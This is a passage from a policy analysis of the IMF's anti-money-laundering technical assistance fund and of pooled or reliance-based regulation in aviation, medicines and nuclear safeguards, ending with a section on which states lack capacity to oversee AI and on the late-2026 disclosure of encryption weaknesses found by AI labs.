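Oomes and colleagues did five case studies, interviewed people inside and outside the IMF, and analysed the IMF's database of project results. They also surveyed 309 people, of whom 101 replied. Of these, 68 were IMF staff or experts working for the IMF, and only 25 came from the governments receiving help. IMF officials agreed the choice of case studies and discussed the findings with the evaluators before publication. The evaluators based no conclusion on a single source, but most of their sources had some stake in the fund.

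The fund still received mixed marks. On a scale that seems to run to 4, it scored 3.5 for relevance, 3 for effectiveness, 2.5 for impact and 2 for sustainability, its lowest mark.

The database is more useful if we separate outputs from outcomes. An output is what a project produces directly, such as a draft law, a manual or a trained inspector. An outcome is a change in what the system does, such as more investigations, more confiscated property or better effectiveness ratings. The IMF calls both "outcomes" and rates them from 1 (not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved).

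| What the project aimed for | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The country's laws match the FATF standard | 2.6 |
| Supervisors focus on the areas of greatest risk | 2.5 |
| The system achieves the FATF's effectiveness goals | 2.0 |
| Officials have a baseline understanding of their own legal framework | 1.6 |

So the IMF did better at getting laws drafted than at helping officials understand the rules they already had. These averages run to August 2024 and include unfinished projects, which lower them. As of April 2026, the IMF rated 79 percent of the targets in completed projects as largely or fully achieved, compared with 61 percent across all projects.

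Many of the ratings are weak measures of quality, though. Project managers often recorded the starting point as 0 and the target as 1, a scale that can show whether a manual exists but not whether inspectors use it. One donor complained that the IMF had no case studies of countries using their new laws to tackle money laundering. The evaluators agreed that the fund's effect on laundering itself was "not yet measured well".

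This is partly because laundering is hard to measure. A country with better investigators may record more of it because they find more. But the IMF could still compare the next effectiveness ratings of countries it helped with those of similar countries whose requests it turned down. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since the IMF is more likely to accept requests from committed governments, but it would be much better than asking IMF staff whether a project went well.

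Indonesia provides some of the better evidence now available, because the assessment of results came from outside the IMF. From 2016, an IMF team made eight missions there to help the financial services regulator supervise firms according to risk. The country's later mutual evaluation found that this regulator had the most advanced risk-based system of any supervisor in Indonesia. The regulator may have been the strongest agency to begin with, though, and Indonesia has a far larger civil service than most countries that ask for help.

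### Laws that nobody applies

Countries can quickly improve their technical ratings by copying the FATF's requirements into national law. An IMF team advised Tajikistan to write a new law that followed the standard's structure more closely, and the country enacted one in March 2023. Critics worry that such laws create duties that no local agency can enforce. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues that countries tend to treat the rules as a "check-the-box exercise" and do the minimum needed to avoid a listing or a poor rating.

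The IMF counted its project in Guinea among those completed with concrete results, after the government amended its law and approved new regulations. But the government had not implemented decrees that IMF staff had helped write on officials' asset declarations, and the central bank lacked the resources to supervise banks properly. The IMF also helped Vietnam with a new law, which took effect in March 2023, but in October 2026 the FATF put the country on notice for slow reform.

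Even so, starting with the law makes sense. A prosecutor can't charge someone with an offence that doesn't exist, and a law remains in force when the official who drafted it leaves. Namibia passed more than 16 pieces of legislation with help from the IMF, and this legislation led to better ratings on 15 Recommendations. The FATF grey-listed Namibia anyway, but it got off the list faster than most countries that left around the same time.

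Technical assistance falls short when it ends once a law is passed. In Suriname, it continued after parliament passed a new law in November 2022. The central bank and the gaming board asked for help in supervising banks, money changers and casinos, and the IMF extended the project. An IMF adviser has since helped the gaming board develop questionnaires and inspection procedures for casinos.

Oomes and colleagues think that assistance works best when an IMF loan requires the same reforms, as Pakistan's loans did while the country was on the grey list. Such conditions are still rare, and many of them require documents. El Salvador's government had to submit a law on cryptocurrency firms, and Papua New Guinea's had to update guidance for banks and other firms. A government can meet either condition without inspecting any firms. When the IMF reviewed its strategy in 2023, a few of its directors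 said they preferred tailored assistance to loan conditions for dealing with these problems.

Technical assistance can produce new rules cheaply. For US$290,000, the IMF advised 15 countries on publishing the real owners of companies that won public contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eleven issued regulations, at a cost of about US$26,000 each, while the other four lost interest or lacked the political will. The IMF then left its country staff to check whether governments were publishing the names. It budgeted US$172,000 for a follow-up project, but few countries took up the offer, and the project closed after spending US$11,000.

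### Help just before an evaluation

Countries receive much of this assistance just before an evaluation or just after failing one. The IMF's project in Guyana began in February 2023 with training for the coming evaluation, including mock interviews. The IMF's *AML/CFT Trust Fund—2026 Technical Assistance Catalog* (2026) lists preparation for evaluations as a standard service. The objection is that officials learn to describe their system well without learning to run it better.

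Coaching can help a country with poor records prove what it has done, but it can't produce convictions that never happened. In Guyana, the team also pointed out weaknesses that the government could still fix in time. The deadline itself is useful, since Oomes and colleagues found that officials felt more ownership of projects when an evaluation was approaching.

An evaluation can leave the smallest agencies with too few staff to make use of technical assistance. An IMF project was supposed to strengthen Timor-Leste's financial intelligence unit, but the unit answered few of the IMF's messages in 2022 because it was short of people and two of its staff were coordinating the country's evaluation.

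In 2023 the IMF responded to the problem of late help with a project for countries that had done badly in an evaluation but weren't yet on the grey list. It aimed to give them a head start on their likely action plans. Once a country is listed, many donors can step in. In the year to April 2026 the IMF held back from helping some countries under FATF review, in part because other donors were already providing plenty. The FATF's new rules keep more poor states off the grey list, so if donors follow the list, those states may get less help.

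### Trained staff leave

Staff turnover was the main reason for the fund's low sustainability score. Private banks value people who understand the rules on money laundering, and can usually pay them more than a ministry can. One IMF expert pointed out in the survey that when these people leave, their training may do little for the agency's understanding in the long run. In one case study, turnover had left officials unable to follow the assistance, and they said they needed something more basic.

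About a quarter of survey respondents thought the IMF did too little to make results last. Some IMF staff replied that they can't control which employees a government keeps. That is true, but a project can train several people instead of one and put what they learn into written procedures. The evaluators found that projects did this unevenly, and in a very small agency there may be nobody else to train.

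The IMF's main answer is long-term advisers, who stay in touch with officials between missions so that projects don't stall when the visiting team leaves. They cost about half as much as IMF headquarters staff. The fund had spent US$10.3 million on them by April 2026, a third of its total. But there are only five, each covering a region. If the 45 countries with projects in the year to April 2026 were divided evenly among them, each adviser would have nine. An adviser can't sit beside a new bank inspector for months. Advisers leave too, and three of the five posts became vacant through retirement that same year.

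Another answer is for peers to teach each other. The adviser for English-speaking Africa led a course on bank supervision in Tanzania, where officials from the central banks of Eswatini, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda explained how they do the job. This fits requests some recipients made to the evaluators for more examples from the region and less general material. Peers also remain nearby after the project ends. But nobody seems to have tested whether officials taught this way perform better, and small administrations can spare few people to work as teachers or assessors.

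Training a supervisor that several countries share spreads the benefit further. In 2026 the IMF proposed a US$221,000 project with the regional authorities that oversee banks and other financial firms in 14 West and Central African countries. The project would cost about US$16,000 per country, and staff resignations in any one country would matter less.

### Who sets the priorities

Donors to the IMF's fund have to approve each project and any change of more than 20 percent in its budget. Some have strong preferences about which countries should get help. Oomes and colleagues thought the donors' role made it harder to follow a strategy based on clear criteria and slowed the transfer of money from stalled projects to promising ones.

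The evaluators wanted the fund to spend more where laundering could do the most economic damage. In support, they cited Kida and Paetzold's IMF research on grey-listing, but misquoted the fall in direct investment as 30 percent of GDP instead of 3.0 percent.

Donors have favoured lower-income countries, which protects the states with the weakest administrations, but directing assistance to where illicit money flows would help more financial centres. By 2026, only 11 percent of the fund's third-phase spending had gone to low-income countries, and 38 percent to upper-middle-income ones. The IMF was also asking donors for US$214,000 to help Cyprus, a high-income EU member, because large sums cross its borders.

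Helping Cyprus may well stop more laundering than helping South Sudan. But Cyprus could pay for the advice itself, as some richer countries already do, and South Sudan probably couldn't. If the goal is to build capacity where there is none, the donors' preference is better, and the fund should charge countries that can afford it.

### Aid cuts and a shortage of staff

Aid cuts in 2025 and 2026 reduced the assistance available, though it is unclear by how much. Oomes and colleagues listed the US Treasury's assistance as "currently on hold" in July 2025, and reported that the United States had pulled out of several initiatives against corruption and money laundering. The US Agency for International Development, with which the IMF had coordinated projects, closed the same month. The IMF said in its 2026 report that UN agencies were finding it harder to raise money for work on terrorist financing,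 and that it was receiving more requests because of other providers' funding problems.

The IMF's fund had no such shortage of money. The United States isn't one of its twelve donors, and pledges rose from US$36.2 million in April 2025 (IMF 2025) to US$37.8 million a year later. The fund received 48 requests in the year to April 2026, up from 33 requests and expressions of interest three years earlier. Yet its spending fell 40 percent that year, from US$7.1 million to US$4.3 million.

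The IMF attributes the fall partly to the vacant adviser posts and partly to urgent work outside the fund, including for richer countries that paid for it themselves. That work took staff away from the countries the fund was meant for. The problem isn't entirely new. One IMF employee had told the evaluators that assistance was "the poor cousin of other workstreams" and the first thing staff put off when they were busy. The fund had also set aside US$535,000 to improve the quality of regional bodies' evaluations, but by April 2026 it had spent only US$30,000 of that, while holding US$8.1 million in cash.

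## How do other international standards reach states without a regulator?

Technical assistance in finance mostly tries to build a working agency in each state. Aviation, medicines and nuclear safeguards offer three less demanding approaches. States can share a regulator, accept the assessments of a better-equipped one, or take on fewer duties because they pose little risk. The best evidence for sharing comes from the Eastern Caribbean, where one aviation authority holds legal powers for six states. Accepting foreign assessments can speed up the approval of medicines, but someone still has to check what pharmacies sell. The nuclear system excused low-risk states from most procedures, but it took three decades to fix an obvious flaw, which was that inspectors had almost no way to confirm that a state was still low-risk.

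### Aviation: shared inspectors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the safety standards for international flights. Governments must license pilots, certify airlines, inspect aircraft and airports, and investigate accidents. According to the Pacific Aviation Safety Office, Pacific aviation ministers heard at a meeting that small island states have the same obligations as large ones despite having far fewer flights.

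Pooling reduces the number of specialists these states need. Suppose ten islands each need six experts, one per field. Separately, they have to find, train and keep 60 people, most of whom will have too little to do. A shared office with two experts per field needs 12, and one resignation doesn't leave a field without an expert.

ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* describes regional safety oversight organisations as a way for states to pool resources when they can't build an effective system alone. Each state remains responsible for safety under the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty. ICAO's platform for these organisations has fifteen participants, including some looser cooperative projects. Some organisations only advise governments and write model regulations. Others inspect airlines and airports on a government's behalf, and a few issue licences and certificates themselves.

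ICAO audits states by asking hundreds of questions about their laws, staff and inspections. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. A state with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions scores 70 percent, which was about the world average in May 2025.

### One authority for six Caribbean states

The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) is a pooled regulator that oversees aviation safety in Saint Lucia, Grenada, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Dominica, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Antigua and Barbuda. It issues licences and certificates under its own act. ECCAA's *E/CAR/CATG Main Priorities and Focus Areas* (2024) gives its audit scores in six areas before and after an ICAO mission in November 2023.

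| Area | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the authority | 40% | 40% |
| Legislation | 59% | 73% |
| Licensing of personnel | 34% | 73% |
| Aircraft operations | 42% | 69% |
| Airworthiness | 77% | 92% |
| Air navigation services | 9% | 46% |

The simple average of the six rose from 44 to 65 percent. This is a large improvement, but missions of this kind mainly check whether a state has fixed earlier failings, so a rise was more likely than a fall. Air navigation improved fivefold but still fell short on more than half the questions. ECCAA reported that many of the region's air navigation providers were understaffed, a problem that a shared regulator can identify but can't fix.

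States that share a regulator also share its safety rating. In May 2020 the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), downgraded the whole Eastern Caribbean group to its lower safety category. Airlines from the group could keep their existing services to the United States but couldn't start new ones. *ECCA on Track to Regain Category One Status* (Antigua.news, 2025) reported that the higher rating depended on each member putting the necessary legislation in place, so one slow legislature can hold up airlines from all the others. The shared regulator was still working to regain the rating when *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing* (Antigua News Room) appeared, during a US government shutdown, and ICAO still lists regaining it as a goal of its support for the region.

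### The Pacific and East Africa

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) has much weaker foundations. Its founding treaty dates from 2004, and ten states eventually ratified it. ICAO (2026) reports that PASO had no full-time inspectors until late 2025, when it appointed one for airports. For other inspections, it sends contractors when a member requests and pays for them. The contractor reports any problems, and the member's own officials have to make the airline or airport fix them. Many Pacific states have fewer than 15 people for all their aviation safety and security work, so even a good inspection may lead to few fixes.

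| State | Last safety audit | Score | Relation to PASO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 2025 | 80.6% | member |
| Fiji | 2019 | 76.3% | associate |
| Samoa | 2010 | 46.9% | member |
| Vanuatu | 2016 | 43.7% | member |
| Marshall Islands | 2010 | 41.7% | outside |
| Tonga | 2019 | 36.8% | member |
| Solomon Islands | 2014 | 32.3% | member |
| Nauru | 2008 | 25.6% | member |
| Palau | 2010 | 19.6% | outside |
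| Micronesia | 2010 | 16.6% | outside |
| Cook Islands | 2013 | 4% | member |
| Kiribati and Tuvalu | never | none | members |

ICAO puts the average score for the 11 audited states at 36.7 percent in May 2025, almost the same as in 2019, while the world average rose from 66.6 to 70.3 percent. The scores in the table average 38.5 percent, so ICAO's figure probably leaves out Papua New Guinea's latest result. ICAO concludes that the region did not improve, but it audited only Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga in those years, so PASO's work for the other states could hardly have changed the average.

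Comparing members with non-members doesn't help much either. PASO's audited members other than Papua New Guinea average 31.5 percent, against 26 percent for the three states outside it. But Nauru's audit took place in the year PASO began work as an organisation, and Samoa's only two years later. Nobody knows whether pooling has improved safety oversight in the Pacific.

The two high scorers, Fiji and Papua New Guinea, built up national authorities instead, each with more than 70 staff. ICAO attributes their progress to this commitment. It thinks most of the other states are unlikely to find such resources, and calls a stronger PASO the only pragmatic option for states that lack them.

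A stronger PASO needs a new legal basis, since members have to delegate functions to it and protect its inspectors from liability. An amended treaty would allow this, but by July 2026 only one state besides the treaty's depositary had ratified it. ICAO's five-year plan would cost about $13 million, with over 60 percent going to training. ICAO rates the risk of missing the plan's timetable as high unless everyone involved commits to it.

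Members' contributions and inspection fees don't cover PASO's costs, so it also depends on funding from Australia and New Zealand. Pacific Aviation Safety Office's *New Zealand five-year funding support for Pacific aviation safety and security* (2021) announced NZ$9.1 million over five years. Divided among ten members, that is NZ$182,000 each a year, which might pay for one or two specialists but not a full authority.

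ICAO has ruled out having one of its own offices carry out the inspections, because it would then be auditing its own work. The regional bodies in finance have a similar but milder conflict of interest. They evaluate members and also arrange help for them, but they don't supervise the members' banks.

East African governments have kept most aviation oversight powers. Their shared agency, CASSOA, began in 2007 with Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda and now has eight members. *Overview of the East African Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency* (Mweni, 2025) describes it as an advisory body. It writes model regulations, provides a common examination system, shares experts between members and runs mock audits. The national authorities remain responsible for certifying and inspecting, and they are CASSOA's main source of money. Mweni lists late contributions, high staff turnover and concerns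 about sovereignty among the agency's problems.

Mweni presents the change in members' audit scores as CASSOA's impact. This comparison can't separate the effect of CASSOA's advice from what national authorities achieved with their own staff. It also can't show how well delegated inspection works, because CASSOA had not yet taken on operational work and only planned to do so within three years. African Pilot (2026) reports that the East African Community's strategy to 2031 calls for every member to delegate at least three functions to CASSOA and to score above the global average.

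*Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan*, an EU-funded draft report, found similar weaknesses across Africa. Konzali, Foillard and Zizi (2025) describe regional organisations that duplicate their members' work or provide services nobody requested. They recommend clarifying the organisations' legal powers before considering mergers. Because governments are reluctant to approve contributions, they also suggest funding the organisations partly through a charge on air travel. Revenue from the charge would vary with traffic, but it wouldn't depend on eight finance ministries paying on time.

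A state that hands over inspections also needs assurance that the shared body is competent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes a programme that scores regional organisations for this purpose. CASSOA was the first to be assessed under the revised version, in October 2024. Mweni says the assessors found a strong organisation and good regulations but weaknesses in training, coordination and the use of resources. The programme is voluntary and the organisation being assessed pays for it, so the poorest organisations may put it off.

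ICAO's audits of states are slow as well. It carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and has audited 187 states since 1999. Even if all 20 had been full audits, auditing all 187 states at that pace would take more than nine years. Nauru's score is now 18 years old, and ICAO is considering whether to put a time limit on results.

### Shared bank supervisors

Finance has some of the strongest pooled regulators. The West African Monetary Union's banking commission supervises banks in eight countries, and its Central African counterpart, COBAC, covers six. Both can inspect and discipline banks in any member state. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank supervises banks in the same six states as the aviation authority, plus the British territories of Anguilla and Montserrat.

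These arrangements depend on monetary unions. Countries that share a currency have a strong reason to care about each other's banks, because a bank failure in one country can drain the reserves they share. They also have a central bank with its own income, which can fund supervisors more reliably than annual dues can. PASO has neither advantage. The example is therefore encouraging for countries already in a monetary union, but other groups of small states may find it hard to copy.

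A shared supervisor covers only part of the FATF standard. Each state still needs a financial intelligence unit, investigators, prosecutors and courts, and someone has to supervise casinos, lawyers and estate agents. Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire have the same banking commission, yet both ended up on the grey list, so sharing a bank supervisor isn't enough to keep a state off it. Côte d'Ivoire got off the list in less than half the time Burkina Faso needed. Their action plans and starting points differed, and Burkina Faso was fighting an insurgency, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the commission is.

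Sharing a bank supervisor creates a risk similar to the one in Caribbean aviation. If the supervisor inspects banks badly, evaluators may find the same weakness in every member, and no government can correct it alone.

### Medicines: using another regulator's assessment

Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator has to judge whether it is safe, effective and properly made, which takes chemists, doctors and factory inspectors. A small country can avoid most of this work through reliance, which means using another authority's assessment in place of its own or as a basis for it.

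The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure that lets national regulators use its assessments of medicines. WHO first assesses a medicine, in a process called prequalification. The manufacturer then applies to the national regulator and agrees to let WHO share its confidential assessment and inspection reports. The regulator checks that the product is the same one, made at the same site to the same specifications, and considers whether local conditions matter, such as heat or humidity during storage. It then makes its own decision, with a target of 90 days, whereas a full review can take a year or more.

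The manufacturer usually pays a fee to both WHO and the national regulator, and donors cover much of the rest of WHO's cost. A small country that relies on WHO therefore pays only to check an expensive assessment that would have been done anyway.

The target suggests how much time reliance could save, but it is weaker evidence of how much time reliance does save. In August 2025 the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reported that up to 46 of its 47 member states could assess the quality of medical products with shorter approval times. Some of that improvement may come from larger staffs or better computer systems rather than from reliance.

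WHO also helps countries decide which regulators to trust. It grades regulators on a four-level scale, where level 3 means a stable and well-functioning system. Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits* explains that a regulator at level 3 can become a WHO Listed Authority after a further evaluation. Others can then use its assessments with more confidence. European Pharmaceutical Review's *European authorities recognised for leading medicine regulatory oversight* reported that 33 regulators had received this status. WHO is extending the approach to medical devices, and Eglovitch's (2026) *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* reported an interim list of 12 authorities in July.

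Relatively few countries have reached level 3. WHO surveys in 2018 found that only 30 percent of national regulators could regulate medical products effectively (Brennan, 2019, *WHO Lays Out Five-Year Regulatory Action Plan*). In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3, joining Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe (WHO, 2026, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*). WHO puts Egypt in a different region, so nine of the 47 states in its African Region, or 19 percent, have reached this level. In 2018 the region had one or two, depending on which WHO count is right.

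A regulator that loses money or staff may also stop meeting the standard for its grade, so WHO reassesses regulators. South Africa first reached level 3 for vaccines in 2022, and in August 2026 its medicines regulator announced that WHO had confirmed the rating after a new review (SAHPRA, 2026). Relying on other countries' regulators works better with repeated checks like this than with a permanent list of trusted countries.

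African states are adding a shared agency to pool some of their work on regulating medicines. The treaty creating the African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, came into force in 2021. The agency is now operational, according to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. It is meant to coordinate joint assessments and inspections, which should help national regulators with products that few of them could review alone. It doesn't replace those regulators, and governments still decide which medicines to allow. The agency is too new to judge by its results.

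Reliance works less well for products that the trusted authorities never review. A European regulator has little reason to assess a malaria medicine that no company plans to sell in Europe. WHO's prequalification fills part of this gap. The European Medicines Agency also gives opinions on medicines intended only for use outside the EU, including one on the first malaria vaccine in 2015.

The larger gap comes after approval. A foreign assessment can establish that a factory makes a good tablet, but it can't show whether the box on a pharmacy shelf in Maputo is genuine. The WHO Regional Office for Africa found that only 25 countries, just over half its membership, regularly checked all the kinds of medical product on their markets. At least 673 regulatory staff from 39 countries received support between 2018 and 2024, or about 17 per country over the whole period. Market inspectors have to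 work locally, so a ministry that saves money by relying on foreign assessments should spend some of the savings on inspectors.

### Nuclear safeguards: fewer duties for low-risk states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each of these states must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In a country with reactors, the safeguards involve detailed accounts, regular reports and visits by inspectors. Applying all of these measures to an island state with no nuclear industry would waste both the state's time and the IAEA's.

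The small quantities protocol suspends most of these procedures for states with very little material. The limits include one kilogram of plutonium or a roughly equivalent amount of enriched uranium, and ten tonnes of natural uranium. For comparison, the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. About a hundred states have had one of these protocols.

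The IAEA's 1974 standard text for the protocol had three weaknesses. A state didn't have to submit an opening report of the nuclear material it held, so the IAEA largely took its word that it qualified. The IAEA also gave up its usual right to inspect while the protocol applied. And a state building a reactor didn't have to provide the design until six months before nuclear material arrived. A government that wanted to hide something could therefore use the exemption to avoid the checks that might have revealed it.

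These gaps mattered more after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had no such protocol, but the discovery showed that the IAEA couldn't safely rely on what governments declared. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text. It requires an initial report, restores the IAEA's right to inspect, and obliges a state to tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. A state that has or plans a facility can't use the protocol.

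The IAEA's Board couldn't impose the new text, because each existing protocol was an agreement with a state. The agency had to persuade governments one by one, and some still had the original version almost twenty years later. Saudi Arabia signed the old text in 2005, a few months before the change. It later began building a research reactor, but didn't formally ask to give up the protocol and accept full safeguards until 2024.

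The IAEA's regular budget, to which richer members contribute more, covers most of the cost. The state still has to license and keep track of any nuclear material it has and report imports and exports. Even a country with no reactors may have depleted uranium in the shielding of hospital equipment, so one or two officials need to know the rules. The 2005 revision added paperwork for them, but much less than full safeguards would.

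No state is known to have developed nuclear weapons while using the protocol. This is only weak evidence that the protocol works, because few of these states had the material or the industry to try. The stronger argument is that the protocol lets the IAEA spend its inspectors' time on countries with reactors and enrichment plants, and since 2005 it has also let the agency check whether a state still belongs in the low-risk group.

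### What each method requires

Pooling needs a law in every member state that lets the shared body act there. If the body can only advise, a state with no inspectors will have nobody to act on its advice. The body also needs permanent staff and an income that doesn't depend on late contributions. Pooling is easier to start among neighbours with similar laws. Most PASO members, for example, have adopted New Zealand's aviation rules, so an inspector trained for one could fairly easily work in another.

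Reliance requires a competent authority that is willing to share its full reasoning, and a local law that lets the smaller regulator use that reasoning. The product also has to be the same in both places. If the manufacturer changes the formula after approval, the old assessment may no longer apply, so the smaller regulator has to know about the change. The smaller regulator also still needs some capacity of its own to handle problems that appear only when the product is in use.

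Reducing duties for low-risk states works only if outsiders can identify and monitor those states. This is easier with nuclear material because inspectors can weigh it and a reactor takes years to build. It is harder to identify states with a low risk of money laundering, and the FATF's size test for active review measures deposits more directly than risk. Any exemption also needs a rule that ends it when a state's circumstances change, and outsiders need the right to inspect the state before that happens.

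## Which states cannot oversee AI, and what goes undone?

Most governments have no agency that can test an advanced AI model. The international network of institutes that test these models has ten members, and Kenya is the only one that is not a rich country. But testing is only part of overseeing AI, and data protection offices, consumer regulators and cybersecurity teams could do much of the rest. Even governments with experts may still lack the information they need. When American companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption in late 2026, European officials had little reliable information to work with.

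### Counting the gap

AI safety institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks for governments. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator. UK AISI (2026), the UK's institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

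Nine countries therefore have a seat of their own. If the EU's seat counts for all 27 of its states, including France, the network covers those 27 and the other eight countries with their own seats, or 35 in total. That leaves 158 of the UN's 193 members outside.

| Measure | Countries included | UN members left out |
|---|---|---|
| Own seat in the network | 9 | 184 |
| Own seat, or covered by the EU's | 35 | 158 |
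| Party to at least one initiative in the UN's 2024 count | 75 | 118 |
| Party to all of those initiatives | 7 | 186 |

The 158 happens to be close to the number of jurisdictions outside the FATF, but the groups differ. China, India and Brazil belong to the FATF but not the network, while Kenya belongs to the network but not the FATF.

Membership in the network is only a rough guide to who can test a model. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but isn't a member, while Australia joined at the start but didn't announce its own institute until a year later. Established institutes can also have problems. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that the American institute had no head. Members may not be working for countries outside the network, either. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute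 would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The most quoted figure, the 118 in the table, comes from a UN advisory body's 2024 report, and UN Geneva (2025) was still using it. The seven countries that had joined every initiative were all developed. The 118 figure measures participation in international initiatives, not regulatory capacity, since a government could sign every declaration without hiring anyone to oversee AI.

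Two developments since then would change the count. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). China already belonged to some of the earlier initiatives, so at most 28 countries could come off the list of 118, leaving at least 90. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member, also held its first session that month. Counting it would reduce the 118 to zero, but it would not give any government more experts.

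There is no good count of countries with an AI law or regulator. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. But its entries, which include the OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), cover strategies and discussion forums as well as laws. The EU's AI Act covers 27 states, and South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed general AI laws, so at least 30 countries have one. Even in those countries, much depends on what companies choose to do. The UN's scientific panel on AI found more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and concentrated in companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

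### Five tasks

"Overseeing AI" covers jobs that need very different skills. The table gives a rough judgement of which ones an ordinary agency could take on.

| Task | Does it need rare AI expertise? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Yes, plus access to the model | A few specialist institutes |
| Receiving incident reports | Only for unusual cases | Consumer regulator or cyber response team |
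| Supervising companies and public bodies that use AI | Seldom | Data protection, banking and health regulators; state auditors |
| Responding to AI-aided attacks | Some | Cyber response team, telecoms regulator, police |
| Controlling large data centres | Little for permits, more for checking what customers do | Planning, energy, telecoms and customs authorities |

Specialists test a model by giving it tasks that call for abilities people could misuse, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and seeing how far it gets. They also try to get around its safeguards. They then have to judge whether the results are alarming or whether the model adds little to what a competent person could already do. The UN panel reported that there are still no robust ways to evaluate AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, so even the best institutes can't test AI fully.

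Building such a team in every country would be a poor use of money. Suppose a minimal team has ten specialists at $200,000 a year each. It would cost $2 million a year, about 27 times what the IMF's anti-money-laundering fund planned to spend on its average country. If all 158 states outside the network did the same, they would need 1,580 specialists and $316 million a year, mostly to repeat the same tests on the same models. Finding the specialists would be even harder. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that most technical expertise and investment was in a few countries and companies, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

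An advanced model is much the same product in Nairobi as in London, so a state can rely on another country's tests of it about as well as it can rely on another country's assessments of medicines. The main exception is local use, because a model's safeguards may work less well in a language that its developer barely tested, and a foreign institute may never check. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing. A small state would benefit from such testing without employing any testers, provided someone shared the results with it.

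Testers also need access to the model, which a foreign government can cut off. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce. The suspension affected users in Europe and elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). An institute testing those models through an ordinary customer account would presumably have lost access too.

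Incident reporting is much easier to set up. A clerk can record what happened, who was harmed and which product was involved, then send the report to the developer and to an institute abroad. Sharing reports matters most for small countries. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a country with 20,000 conversations a year will have about two cases, which could easily look like bad luck. Ten such countries that shared reports would have about 20, enough to reveal a pattern.

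Supervising the companies and public bodies that use AI mostly means asking ordinary questions about their decisions. Suppose a bank's lending software approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one region and 420 of 1,000 from another, though the two groups have similar incomes and debts. The regulator can demand an explanation, and check that rejected applicants have someone to complain to, without knowing how the software works. But it needs the legal power to get the data and a few people who are comfortable with statistics.

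Attacks are harder to deal with because attackers are improving quickly. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. The centre blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. Most of the remedies are familiar, such as installing updates, replacing old equipment and keeping backups. But a response team of three people may have to do this for a whole government, and it will have less time as attackers get faster.

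Evidence from finance gives reason for caution about all of these existing agencies. Guinea passed a better anti-money-laundering law while its central bank still lacked the resources to supervise banks properly. A data protection office with a broad mandate and two employees would be in much the same position, and would have no time to take on AI.

### Who learned about the encryption flaws

In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) published their joint statement on December 5. The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Neither company has given exact dates for the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much warning the government had.

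Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not say which ones. Other close allies may have had a similar briefing. The companies' statement mentions no government except the American one.

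Everyone else could learn of it on December 2, when three US agencies issued a public warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance the same day, mainly for America's most sensitive networks and their contractors. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said the next day that it shared the concerns, and that German cybersecurity authorities did not rule out bringing forward their deadlines for new encryption.

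Two days before the warning, Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on the newer standards meant to replace today's encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described even cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was. A ministry without a cryptographer would have had little chance of telling the two discoveries apart.

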